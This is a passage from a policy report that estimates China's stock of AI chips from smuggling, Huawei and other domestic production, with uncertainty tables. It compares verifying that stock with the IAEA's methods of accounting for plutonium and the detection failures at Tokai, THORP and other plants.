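| Line, through 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of variance, independent | Share of variance, correlated |
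|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 89% | 68% |
| Huawei, 2024–2025 | 710,000 | 550,000–940,000 | 7% | 17% |
| Other Chinese designers, 2025 | 145,000 | 70,000–290,000 | 3% | 8% |
| Legal Nvidia chips | 400,000 | 320,000–480,000 | 1% | 5% |
| Cambricon, 2024–2025 | 35,000 | 25,000–45,000 | <1% | 1% |
| AMD, 2025 | 24,000 | 8,000–40,000 | <1% | 1% |
| Retirements | −20,000 | 0 to −45,000 | <1% | <1% |
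| **Total, independent errors** | **2.0 million** | **1.55–2.9 million** | | |
| **Total, correlated errors** | **2.0 million** | **1.3–3.2 million** | | |

The total has a standard deviation of about 440,000 H100e if the errors are independent and 580,000 if they are correlated. The median matches the roughly 2 million derived from Epoch AI's import data, but this isn't independent confirmation because most of the inputs also come from Epoch AI.

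A correlation of 0.5 across the whole table is probably too high. The Chinese lines share sources of error, including unverified chip ratings and a small group of analysts, but if only those lines are correlated, σ rises to just 457,000. There is less reason to expect a mistake about Huawei's production to come with a mistake in the same direction about smuggling. Some errors should offset each other, since any stored memory that Huawei didn't get was available to its Chinese competitors.

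Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty either way. With independent errors, knowing Huawei's output exactly would lower σ only from 440,000 to 423,000, whereas knowing the smuggled total exactly would lower it to about 150,000. The disagreement among SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and the Commerce Department over Huawei's output therefore matters a great deal for judging China's chip industry but much less for estimating the country's stock of AI chips.

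The account also leaves out Ascend chips made before 2024, the smaller designers' earlier chips and the 1.4 million unexplained Nvidia cards in IDC's figures. Including any of these would raise the total, and the Nvidia cards alone could bring it to about 2.2 million.

### Production and imports in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It reached this estimate by adding up the number of chips that each source of memory could support.

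| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably a type called LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stored foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 because they thought domestic HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The two forecasts broadly agree about domestic HBM. They differ mainly because Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to run out sooner and considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

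Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, or about 130,000 H100e at the 590's rating. The memory balance makes this doubtful. At 80 gigabytes per chip and a packaging yield of 80 percent, Cambricon would need 50 million gigabytes of HBM. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's Chinese competitors together had a stockpile of 42 million gigabytes, used part of it in 2025, and would get around 8 million more from CXMT in 2026. To reach its target, Cambricon would need smuggled HBM or another type of memory.

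Market shares are a poor guide to imports. TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026 (Deng, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026). IDC put Nvidia and AMD's share at 59 percent in 2025, so TrendForce and IDC are clearly measuring different things. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, but concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to establish (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

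Even if the share were correct, the computing power would be uncertain because foreign chips differ in performance. Applying TrendForce's 21 percent to DIGITIMES's forecast for Chinese chips implies about 560,000 foreign cards in 2026. They would provide 85,000 H100e if they were all as powerful as H20s, and 560,000 if they were all H200s. Nvidia had US licences to sell H200s to China but had shipped none by the end of January 2026.

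Adding the forecast for Huawei, Cambricon's full target and another 145,000 H100e from the other designers would bring China's stock to about 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2026, before any imports. If smugglers matched their 2025 total of 480,000, the stock would be 3.6 million. Another 560,000 H200s would raise it to 4.2 million.

### Memory without a named maker

Analysts can use memory to set an upper limit on chip production:

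chips ≤ (stored + domestic + smuggled memory) × packaging yield ÷ memory per chip

This check worked fairly well while most Ascends used memory from the foreign stockpile. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, the 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.3 million 910Cs or 2.6 million 910Bs. Either total equals 0.9 to 1.0 million H100e, so the limit hardly depends on the mix of chips, which the analysts dispute. Smuggled memory could raise the limit.

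By late 2026, the domestic term had become much harder to estimate. Huawei ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it, and no Chinese manufacturer is known to produce HBM in volume (Downing, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, 2026). CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, began making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type, in 2026 (The Information, *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). T-Head and Cambricon are testing it and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) puts CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix.

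These reports are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and XMC would supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. CXMT may make more of an older type of HBM than it has disclosed. Alternatively, Huawei may have another supplier, be relabelling foreign memory, or have made fewer 950DTs. If it is relabelling memory, an analyst might count that memory twice, once as smuggled and once as domestic.

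Adding up the known sources of HBM no longer gives an upper limit on Huawei's production. An inspector can't treat the unknown supplier's output as zero, and every 10 million gigabytes from it would support about 83,000 950DTs, or 42,000 H100e. A limit based on HBM would also miss all 750,000 950PRs, which account for 43 percent of Huawei's expected computing power in 2026.

A limit based on China's total capacity for making memory wafers would be safer but very loose. CXMT can process about 300,000 wafers a month, and Epoch AI expects only about a tenth of them to go to HBM by the end of 2026. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity, though in 2025 CXMT still lacked the equipment to convert its lines. Ten million stacks of 24 gigabytes would be enough for 2 million 950DTs, or about 1 million H100e, which is eight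 times as much as Epoch AI attributes to domestic HBM in 2026.

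## How nuclear inspectors test for missing material

The estimate that China has 2 million H100e can't be tested against a measurement, because nobody physically counts the country's AI chips. Nuclear plants, however, regularly take inventory of their plutonium, and statisticians have worked out how much could go missing before the figures would show it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects to check that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes accountancy as the fundamental measure, with cameras, seals and other surveillance as complements.

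### Why a reprocessing plant can't count its plutonium

Spent fuel arrives at a reprocessing plant in assemblies, which inspectors can count. The plant then chops up the fuel, dissolves it in acid and chemically separates the plutonium. From that point until the operator seals the product in containers, the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes in solution, and the operator has to calculate its mass:

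plutonium = volume of solution × concentration

A tank of 5,000 litres at 4 grams of plutonium per litre holds 20 kg. Instruments in the tank measure the volume, and a laboratory measures the concentration in a sample, so the instruments, the sampling and the analysis all add errors. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment or leaves in waste, where it is hard to measure. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives an expected σ of 4 percent for a store of scrap and 25 percent for a store of waste.

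A vault of sealed cans is much easier to check. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay, 1989) explains that inspectors can count the cans, confirm their identities and examine the seals. Any discrepancy there points to a mistake or worse. AI chips can also be counted, but an estimate based on revenue or wafers multiplies several uncertain quantities, as a plutonium measurement does.

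The operator divides the plant into material balance areas. For each one, the operator must be able to measure everything that crosses the boundary and, when necessary, everything inside. A balance period runs from one physical inventory to the next, typically a year. At the end of the period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

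If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 120 kg, its MUF is 30 kg. The residual in a national chip account is calculated the same way. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain. Measurement errors alone will almost always make the MUF nonzero, so inspectors need to know how large it could be at a plant that has diverted nothing.

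### Random and systematic errors

Random and systematic errors in a plutonium account combine like the local and shared errors in quarterly chip estimates. A badly calibrated gauge distorts every batch in the same direction, just as one wrong price distorts every quarter. For receipts or shipments made up of n equal batches with a total mass of T, the formula is

σ_flow = T × √(δ_systematic² + δ_random² ÷ n)

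Each δ is the σ of that error divided by the amount measured. If the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent, the variance of MUF is the sum of their variances.

Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it in 400 batches of 20 kg, once on the way in and once on the way out. The errors below are invented, but they give a total close to the 1 percent of throughput that the IAEA expects for plutonium reprocessing.

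| Source of error | Assumed σ | Contribution to σ of MUF |
|---|---|---|
| Random, receipts and shipments | 1% per batch | 6 kg |
| Systematic, receipts and shipments | 0.7% for each flow | 79 kg |
| Opening and closing inventories | 5 kg each | 7 kg |
| **Total** | | **80 kg** |

The random error per batch is larger than the systematic error but contributes almost nothing to the total. Measuring every batch four times would halve the random contribution to 3 kg and leave the total at about 80 kg. Large plants are so hard to check because the systematic contribution grows in proportion to the number of batches. If the plant processed twice as many batches, the random contribution would rise only from 6 to 8 kg, but the systematic one would double to 158 kg.

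Better calibration reduces the total error more than repeating measurements does. If the operator recalibrated the instruments every month and each calibration had an independent error, the systematic errors would partly cancel over the year and the total σ would fall to 25 kg. If every calibration used the same faulty reference standard, all the months would still share that standard's error.

### The smallest loss a test can detect

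The basic test raises an alarm if MUF exceeds a threshold. Inspectors set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm probability and looking up z, the matching number of standard deviations. For a 5 percent false-alarm probability, z is 1.645, so the threshold for the example plant is 1.645 × 80 kg, or about 132 kg.

A loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to lower MUF as to raise it. To be detected with a probability of 95 percent, the loss has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold. The general formula is

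smallest detectable loss = (z for false alarms + z for detection) × σ

For the example plant, the smallest detectable loss is 3.29 × 80 = 263 kg, or 33 times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. At these probabilities, the smallest detectable loss equals the full width of the 90% interval.

Other choices of probability change the answer less than one might hope:

| False-alarm probability | Detection probability | Multiple of σ | Smallest detectable loss |
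|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 3.61 | 289 kg |
| 5% | 95% | 3.29 | 263 kg |
| 5% | 90% | 2.93 | 234 kg |
| 20% | 90% | 2.12 | 170 kg |
| 5% | 50% | 1.64 | 132 kg |

If 8 kg went missing, the test with a 5 percent false-alarm probability would raise an alarm about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than if nothing were missing. Detecting 8 kg with 95 percent probability would require a σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the plant's throughput.

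The physicist Marvin Miller reached a similar result in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant. His estimate was 246 kg, according to Lyman (2005), *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* That figure implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes at 1 percent error. Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms to improve their chance of detecting a theft. The table shows that this would achieve little on its own, since even with a false alarm every five years on average, the smallest detectable loss would still be enough for 21 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

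### The IAEA's goals

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be excluded, and this amount allows for losses during manufacture. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. These goals roughly match the time needed to turn each material into weapon parts.

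| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors can take longer in countries where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

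The 2001 edition gives detection probabilities of 90 percent ("high") and 20 percent ("low") for planning inspections, and a false-alarm probability of 5 percent or less. The 2022 edition adds a medium detection probability of 50 percent and gives 1 percent as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability. The detection probabilities determine how many items inspectors sample. They don't mean the IAEA has a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg from a large plant's material balance.

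The numbers have always been guidelines rather than strict requirements. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed them provisionally in 1977. Cochran thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. He also objects that a month is longer than a country would need to make weapon parts from separated plutonium, yet too short for diplomatic pressure to stop it, so inspectors could meet the goal for timely detection and still be too late.

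For a time the IAEA had a second, looser goal based on what accountancy could detect at each plant, using the same 3.29σ formula. Lyman notes that this goal had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991. Removing it did not reduce σ. Lyman suggests the removal could be seen as a way to hide how poorly accountancy performed, although others saw it as an attempt to raise standards.

### Closing the balance more often

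With a shorter balance period, less plutonium passes through the plant between inventories, so systematic error has less effect. The next table applies the earlier assumptions to the 8-tonne plant, with 5 percent false alarms and 95 percent detection for each test.

| Balance period | Throughput | σ of MUF | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 262 kg |
| Quarter | 2,000 kg | 21 kg | 70 kg |
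| Month | 667 kg | 10 kg | 32 kg |
| Week | 154 kg | 7 kg | 24 kg |

Monthly balances make abrupt diversion, in which someone removes the material all at once, much easier to detect. They also shorten the wait for a result from as much as a year to about a month. Weekly balances add much less, because most of the remaining error comes from the opening and closing inventories. Even if almost nothing flowed through the plant between inventories, the smallest detectable loss would still be 23 kg, nearly three significant quantities.

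A plant with no missing material would also have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year if it faced twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Limiting the yearly chance to 5 percent would raise the smallest loss a monthly test can detect from 32 to 42 kg.

Stopping and emptying a plant every month would be expensive, so in near-real-time accounting the operator keeps the plant running, updates the records continuously and gives inspectors the data soon afterwards. If instruments can't measure the plutonium inside a piece of equipment, the operator has to estimate it and state the uncertainty. These estimates are likely to be less accurate than measurements of an emptied plant. If the σ of each inventory were 10 kg instead of 5, the smallest loss detectable in a month would rise from 32 to 52 kg. Lyman doubts that operators always do near-real-time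 accounting as well as they say, and cites a British plant that took months to notice a large leak.

A smaller plant could detect smaller losses. Barker, Hargreaves and colleagues, in *Safeguards modeling for studies of pyroprocessing input accountancy and fuel impacts*, simulated a plant that would separate plutonium electrically in molten salt and process 25 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With balances every 30 days, σ was about 2.1 kg, so a single test could detect a loss of 6.9 kg, less than a significant quantity. But their design relies on a new way of scanning fuel, and no existing radiation source is strong enough to scan it at the speed and precision they want.

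### Tests for slow diversion

Frequent balances are much less effective at detecting protracted diversion, in which someone removes a little material at a time. Each month's loss can be too small to notice, so inspectors need a test that combines the balances from several months.

The simplest test is cumulative MUF, the running total of MUF over successive periods. Each month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory, so the intermediate inventories cancel when inspectors add the monthly MUFs. Twelve monthly MUFs therefore sum to exactly the annual MUF, with the same σ of 80 kg. If someone took 10 kg a month, or 120 kg in a year, an annual test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect it about 45 percent of the time.

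If the two years' errors were independent, waiting another year would raise the detection probability to 69 percent, because the loss would double to 240 kg while σ rose only to 113 kg. If the same calibration error persisted from year to year, σ would grow in proportion to the loss, and the probability would stay at about 45 percent no matter how long a steady theft continued.

Page's test, named after the statistician E. S. Page, is designed to notice a loss that begins partway through a series of balances. Inspectors divide each month's MUF by its σ to get x, then update a running score:

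new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + x − k)

They raise an alarm when the score passes a limit, h. The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and resetting negative scores to zero prevents old apparent gains from hiding a new loss. With k = 0.5 and h = 3, six months might look like this:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUF ÷ σ | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
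| Score | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

No single month exceeds the usual threshold of 1.645, but the score passes 3 in the sixth month. If monthly errors are independent, these settings cause a false alarm about once in ten years and detect a steady loss of 1σ a month after six months on average. Testing each month separately with the same false-alarm rate would take about twelve months to detect the same loss.

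Page's test is worse at detecting a sudden loss. If 3σ disappeared in one month, the separate test would raise an alarm that month 73 percent of the time, compared with only 31 percent for Page's test if its score had been zero. Inspectors can run both tests to look for both kinds of diversion, but they then need higher thresholds to keep the same overall false-alarm rate.

Systematic error is a more serious problem, because a constant bias looks like a steady theft. In the example plant, a typical bias would add about 0.7σ to every monthly MUF, more than the allowance of 0.5, so Page's test would eventually raise a false alarm. Analysts can estimate the bias from past balances and subtract it, but if the theft began before those balances, they would subtract the theft too.

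### When the operator falsifies the records

So far, the thief has not falsified any records and has relied on measurement error to hide the loss. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". An operator could instead remove 50 kg and overstate shipments or the closing inventory by the same amount. MUF would then look normal, and no test of MUF could detect the theft, however small the σ of MUF.

To detect this, inspectors measure some of the containers and compare the results with the operator's figures. They extrapolate the differences to the whole stock to get a total that the IAEA calls D, so this kind of theft is called diversion into D. Inspectors can also recalculate MUF from their own measurements, which would reveal the missing 50 kg if their errors were small enough. But as Bonner and colleagues describe, operators often analyse samples in a laboratory, while inspectors use radiation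 detectors at the plant, where conditions are less controlled.

The number of containers to check depends on how the thief spreads the loss:

containers checked = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of containers, d is the number with something missing, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. Suppose a store has 100 containers of 2 kg each. If someone took 8 kg by emptying four containers, inspectors would need to check 44 for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. If the thief took the same 8 kg by removing a tenth of the contents from each of 40 containers, checking six would be enough, but only with an instrument precise enough to detect that a tenth was missing. Inspectors therefore check many containers roughly and a few precisely.

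These comparisons can detect both abrupt and slow diversion as long as the altered containers are still there to measure. They also give the IAEA its own evidence about the size of the operator's errors. Without this evidence, an operator could exaggerate σ to make a suspicious MUF look normal. An operator can also explain a loss by claiming to have discarded more plutonium as waste than it did, unless inspectors verify the amount.

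### The limits in US rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which calls MUF the "inventory difference", sets numerical limits for domestic plants that hold the most sensitive material. According to Barker and colleagues, σ must stay below 0.1 percent of the "active inventory", which is the sum of the opening inventory, closing inventory, receipts and shipments after removing figures that appear more than once.

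For the 8-tonne plant, receipts and shipments alone come to 16 tonnes, so σ could be at most about 16 kg, a fifth of its actual value. Even then, the smallest detectable loss would be 53 kg at the probabilities used above. Barker and colleagues interpret the definition more narrowly, counting only material still in the plant. Their simulations had 500 to 1,900 kg of plutonium in the plant, which limits σ to between 0.5 and 1.9 kg. The σ of 2.1 kg in their example would exceed that limit.

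The United States has no operating commercial reprocessing plant, and it is unclear how the rules would apply to one. The rule for research activities requires an investigation when the inventory difference exceeds both 200 grams of plutonium and three times σ. A 3σ threshold produces a false alarm in about one in 740 tests for an apparent loss, but it misses half of all losses of exactly 3σ. Barker and colleagues also consider a stricter reading, in which exceeding either limit requires an investigation. In their example of normal operation, the difference exceeded 200 grams in 8 of 12 months. Under the stricter reading, the operator would have had to investigate each time, and perhaps stop the plant to recover the plutonium left in its equipment.

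## What accounting found and missed at large plutonium plants

At several large plutonium plants, the amount of material unaccounted for has been enough to make many bombs. Investigators usually found an ordinary cause, such as residue in equipment or poorly measured waste, but this often took years.

### Tokai: plutonium that went into the waste

Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant started operating in 1977. By September 2002, its measurements of incoming plutonium had fallen 206 kg short of the power stations' figures, or about 3 percent of all the plutonium it had processed. This gap is called a shipper-receiver difference. It differs from MUF because one side of the comparison is a calculation. Power stations can't easily measure the plutonium inside spent fuel, so they calculate it from how the reactor used the fuel. The plutonium is first measured at the reprocessing plant, in a tank that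 receives the dissolved fuel.

In April 2003, Japan's science ministry published this breakdown:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Undissolved residue washed from filters into liquid waste, bypassing the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay before measurement, which the records ignored until 1994 | 29 kg |
| Plutonium stuck to the fuel's metal cladding | 12 kg |
| Remaining difference | 59 kg |

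The ministry judged the remaining 59 kg, 0.9 percent of the total, to be consistent with errors in measurement and calculation. It told Japan's Atomic Energy Commission that there was no fear that anyone had removed plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). A 0.9 percent bias in the reactor calculations would explain the whole amount, but so would a slow theft. Lyman also questions how the ministry could give such precise figures for plutonium in cladding and waste, where it is hard to measure.

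Accounting revealed the gap, but finding the main cause required samples from the waste tanks. The IAEA and Japan agreed on random sampling in 1996, and in 1998 the agency reported that its results differed from the operator's declarations (UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*). Correcting the records took another five years, which the ministry admitted was too long. The IAEA said throughout the 2003 disclosures that it remained confident nobody had diverted any material.

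### Powder in the gloveboxes

A second plant at Tokai made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder inside gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that workers reach into through attached gloves. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, PNC, noticed that powder was sticking to the equipment. PNC and the US laboratory Los Alamos built an instrument to measure this residue without opening the boxes, but its readings were uncertain by about 15 percent.

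By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. If all of it was in the gloveboxes and the measurement had a standard deviation of 15 percent, the uncertainty was about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to cut the boxes open and recover the powder. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a US campaign group, made the discrepancy public that year. The group also asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure, as The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported. Japanese officials answered that they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified the residue in April, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter WISE.

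PNC then closed the plant for cleaning and new equipment, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. The likely cause had been known for years, and accounting had recorded the growing total, but PNC had to dismantle the equipment to find out how much plutonium was in it.

An operator's own estimate of residue can be badly wrong. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. Workers had already recovered 22 kg by October 2009, and officials thought the total might reach 39 kg, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

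### THORP: eight months of leaking

At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, dissolved fuel leaked from a broken pipe that led to one of the tanks where the operator first measured it. The leak may have begun in July 2004 and became much worse around 15 January 2005, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). About 83,000 litres spilled onto the floor of a shielded cell. The liquid contained 160 kg of plutonium according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, or 190 kg according to Lyman. Either figure is at least 20 significant quantities.

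Several of the leak detectors were faulty, and the plant's accountants gave the first warning when they noticed an unusual shipper-receiver difference in March 2005. A camera showed the leaked liquid on 20 April. Nuclear Engineering International reports that more than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown.

Accounting thus worked better than the safety instruments but was far too slow to meet the IAEA's one-month detection goal for separated plutonium. Three months might be a fairer comparison, because the leaked plutonium was still mixed with highly radioactive waste. The operator, BNFL, had said in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" at THORP. After the leak, it said the system was meant to provide overall balances and was not designed to track material closer to real time.

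More precise measurements inside the plant would not necessarily have helped. THORP's designers had hoped to close its annual plutonium balance with a standard deviation of 6.7 kg, but a balance starting at the measuring tank would have missed the leak entirely because the leaked liquid never reached that tank. Most of Tokai's missing plutonium also bypassed the measuring tank. In both cases, only the power stations' calculation included the missing plutonium, and it was the least certain figure in the account.

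### Tonnes missing from the US military account

The US Energy Department reported a cumulative inventory difference of 2.8 tonnes of plutonium through 1994, or 2.5 percent of all the plutonium it had produced or acquired. By 2009 the figure had fallen to 2.4 tonnes, mainly because workers recovered material while cleaning up closed sites. For highly enriched uranium, the difference was 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 through 1996. Charles Ferguson discusses these figures in Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014).

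The department thinks that understated waste explains much of the missing plutonium. Its estimate of the plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes between the two reports, partly because it had discarded more material in the meantime. Calculation errors also contributed. Until the early 1970s, US officials used computer models that tended to overstate how much plutonium their reactors made. After they introduced better measurements, the material unaccounted for (MUF) fell by almost a factor of ten. In 1969, staff at a reprocessing plant flushed the vessels to look for more than 40 kg of unaccounted-for plutonium and recovered less than a tenth of it.

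At least one US loss may have been a theft. Sokolski writes that someone stole at least 100 kg of weapons-grade uranium from a defence contractor in the 1960s to help Israel's weapons programme, while Ferguson calls the diversion "alleged". Half a century later, no one can tell from the accounts whether the theft happened. The oldest losses are especially hard to investigate because officials often destroyed the records. In the 1970s the department had to interview former contractors to reconstruct what had happened at some uranium plants.

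### Rokkasho's additional safeguards

Japan's much larger Rokkasho plant was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Its safeguards rely on several kinds of evidence as well as accounting. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) describes the main techniques:

- During construction, inspectors compare the building with its drawings and trace the pipes. Later they can use laser scans to look for changes.
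- Pressure sensors track the level and density of liquid in selected tanks. Software compares each transfer with the expected pattern and raises an alarm if they differ.
- In the area that turns plutonium solution into powder, 142 neutron detectors estimate how much plutonium is in each piece of equipment.
- Cameras, radiation detectors and seals cover places where someone could move material.
- A laboratory at the plant analyses samples without the delay of shipping them to Europe.

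Kuperman and colleagues report that the neutron detectors in these systems have a total uncertainty of 6 percent. They also object that the IAEA shares the laboratory with the plant's operator, which could allow tampering. The IAEA says its partner there is the Nuclear Material Control Centre, which it describes as a Japanese authority.

The whole system has not yet been used through years of full-scale production. In 1995 Rokkasho was expected to open in about 2005, and in 2014 it was expected to open in 2016. But Japan recovered no plutonium from reprocessing in 2025, according to the industry association JAIF.

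### Does it matter that accounting misses the goal?

Miller and Lyman argue that the IAEA should judge its safeguards by whether they can detect the loss of one significant quantity in time. By that standard, accounting at a large plant fails by a wide margin. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), put the smallest detectable loss at an 800-tonne plant at 211 kg, slightly below Miller's figure because the Office assumed less plutonium in the fuel. Even measurements five times as precise would reduce the smallest detectable loss only to about five significant quantities. Lyman adds that the expected error at reprocessing plants was 1 percent in 2001, the same as when Miller wrote in 1990.

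The IAEA's specialists largely accept this arithmetic. Shirley Johnson, who led its safeguards project for Rokkasho, wrote that a 1 percent error there amounts to 80 kg of plutonium and that the agency therefore needs additional measures. Defenders of the system point out that the detection goals began as planning guidelines.

They argue more convincingly that a thief would have to get past physical barriers as well as avoid detection in the plant's material accounts. Removing 8 kg of plutonium from the start of the process would mean draining about 4,000 litres of intensely radioactive liquid through shielded walls, past cameras and tank sensors. When plutonium leaked unnoticed at THORP, the shielded cell kept it inside the building. The physical obstacles are smaller later in the process, where 30 to 40 litres of concentrated solution would be enough. A large plant also has more than 1,000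 openings in its shielding, and IAEA experts admit that they can never completely rule out hidden pipes.

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underestimates them, but that nobody could say by how much. The critics are therefore still right about accounting, and the IAEA is right that accounting is only part of the system, but this doesn't show that the whole system meets the goal. IAEA experts said in the 1990s that they had attained their "inspection goals" at reprocessing plants, but this meant completing an agreed list of checks, which an inspector could do even if 8 kg of plutonium were missing.

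### How chips compare with plutonium

An AI chip account has some large advantages over a plutonium account and, at present, much worse data.

| | Plutonium in a reprocessing plant | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Volume and concentration of a solution | One at a time, with a unique number for each |
| Ordinary losses | Residue, waste and decay | Dies and packages that fail tests |
| Typical σ | About 1% of annual throughput | 22–29% for the estimate of China's stock |
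| Access to records | The operator shares them with inspectors | No inspector has them |
| Evidence about errors | More than 50,000 pairs of operator and inspector measurements by 1995 | A handful of company disclosures |
| Moving the material | Shielding, radiation and monitored exits | An ordinary truck |

Each chip remains a separate object from the time the die is finished until it reaches the data centre. Unlike plutonium, chips don't dissolve or stick to pipes, so an exact count is physically possible and an error like Rokkasho's 80 kg is not inevitable.

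Factory losses are easier to record for chips than for plutonium, but they are also much larger. With the median yields in the B200 example, more than half of the dies never end up in a working chip. If the true die yield were 60 percent and the factory reported 57 percent, it could remove 5 percent of its good dies and its books would still balance. Inspectors would have to check the scrap as well as the finished chips, just as the IAEA had to sample Tokai's waste.

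Outside estimates of chip stocks are much less accurate because they depend on prices, press reports and assumptions about yield. Their error for China's stock is 20 to 30 times the 1 percent error that makes reprocessing plants controversial. The IAEA didn't accept a 15 percent error for the powder in Tokai's gloveboxes, yet Epoch AI's typical estimate of quarterly chip sales has a σ of about 21 percent.

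Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of cooperation. The team behind Rokkasho's safeguards called open cooperation among the IAEA, Japan and the operator the most important factor in their success. Chip smugglers don't cooperate, and a company evading export controls has good reason to hide its suppliers.

### Lessons for a chip account

When inspectors find a discrepancy, they should first look for material that bypassed the point of measurement. At Tokai, this was residue in the waste. For chips, it could be unsold stock such as Nvidia's H20s. Inspectors still need to check a plausible explanation physically, because the plant could have attributed missing plutonium to powder in the gloveboxes even if someone had stolen it.

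An agreement should also set a deadline for that check and say who can order it. PNC could delay opening its gloveboxes because the IAEA was reluctant to treat an unresolved discrepancy as a violation. Delay would be more damaging for chips. In about eight months, the time the THORP leak lasted, 32,000 hidden H100s could finish two 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

Accurate accounts at declared sites would not reveal a secret factory. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme alongside the nuclear sites that the IAEA inspected, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that finding undeclared plants was probably more important than improving the accounts at declared ones. Estimates of wafer, memory and equipment supplies would still be useful even if inspectors had access to every declared chip factory, because a secret one would need these supplies too.

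Companies should keep their production and shipping records even before governments agree on how to use them. The United States tried to reconstruct some of its uranium accounts decades after the material had moved. Most of the world's AI chips are recent enough that the records needed to account for them should still exist.

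## How large an undeclared stock the error bars could hide

Inspectors could apply the mass-balance test from nuclear safeguards to AI chips by comparing a country's declaration with an outside estimate of its stock. The declaration is a single number, so all the statistical error comes from the estimate.

If errors are normally distributed, a mass-balance check with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a hidden stock 95% of the time only if the stock is at least 3.29σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error. This is the full width of the 90% interval, so readers can calculate the limit by subtracting the lower end of a published 90% range from the upper end.

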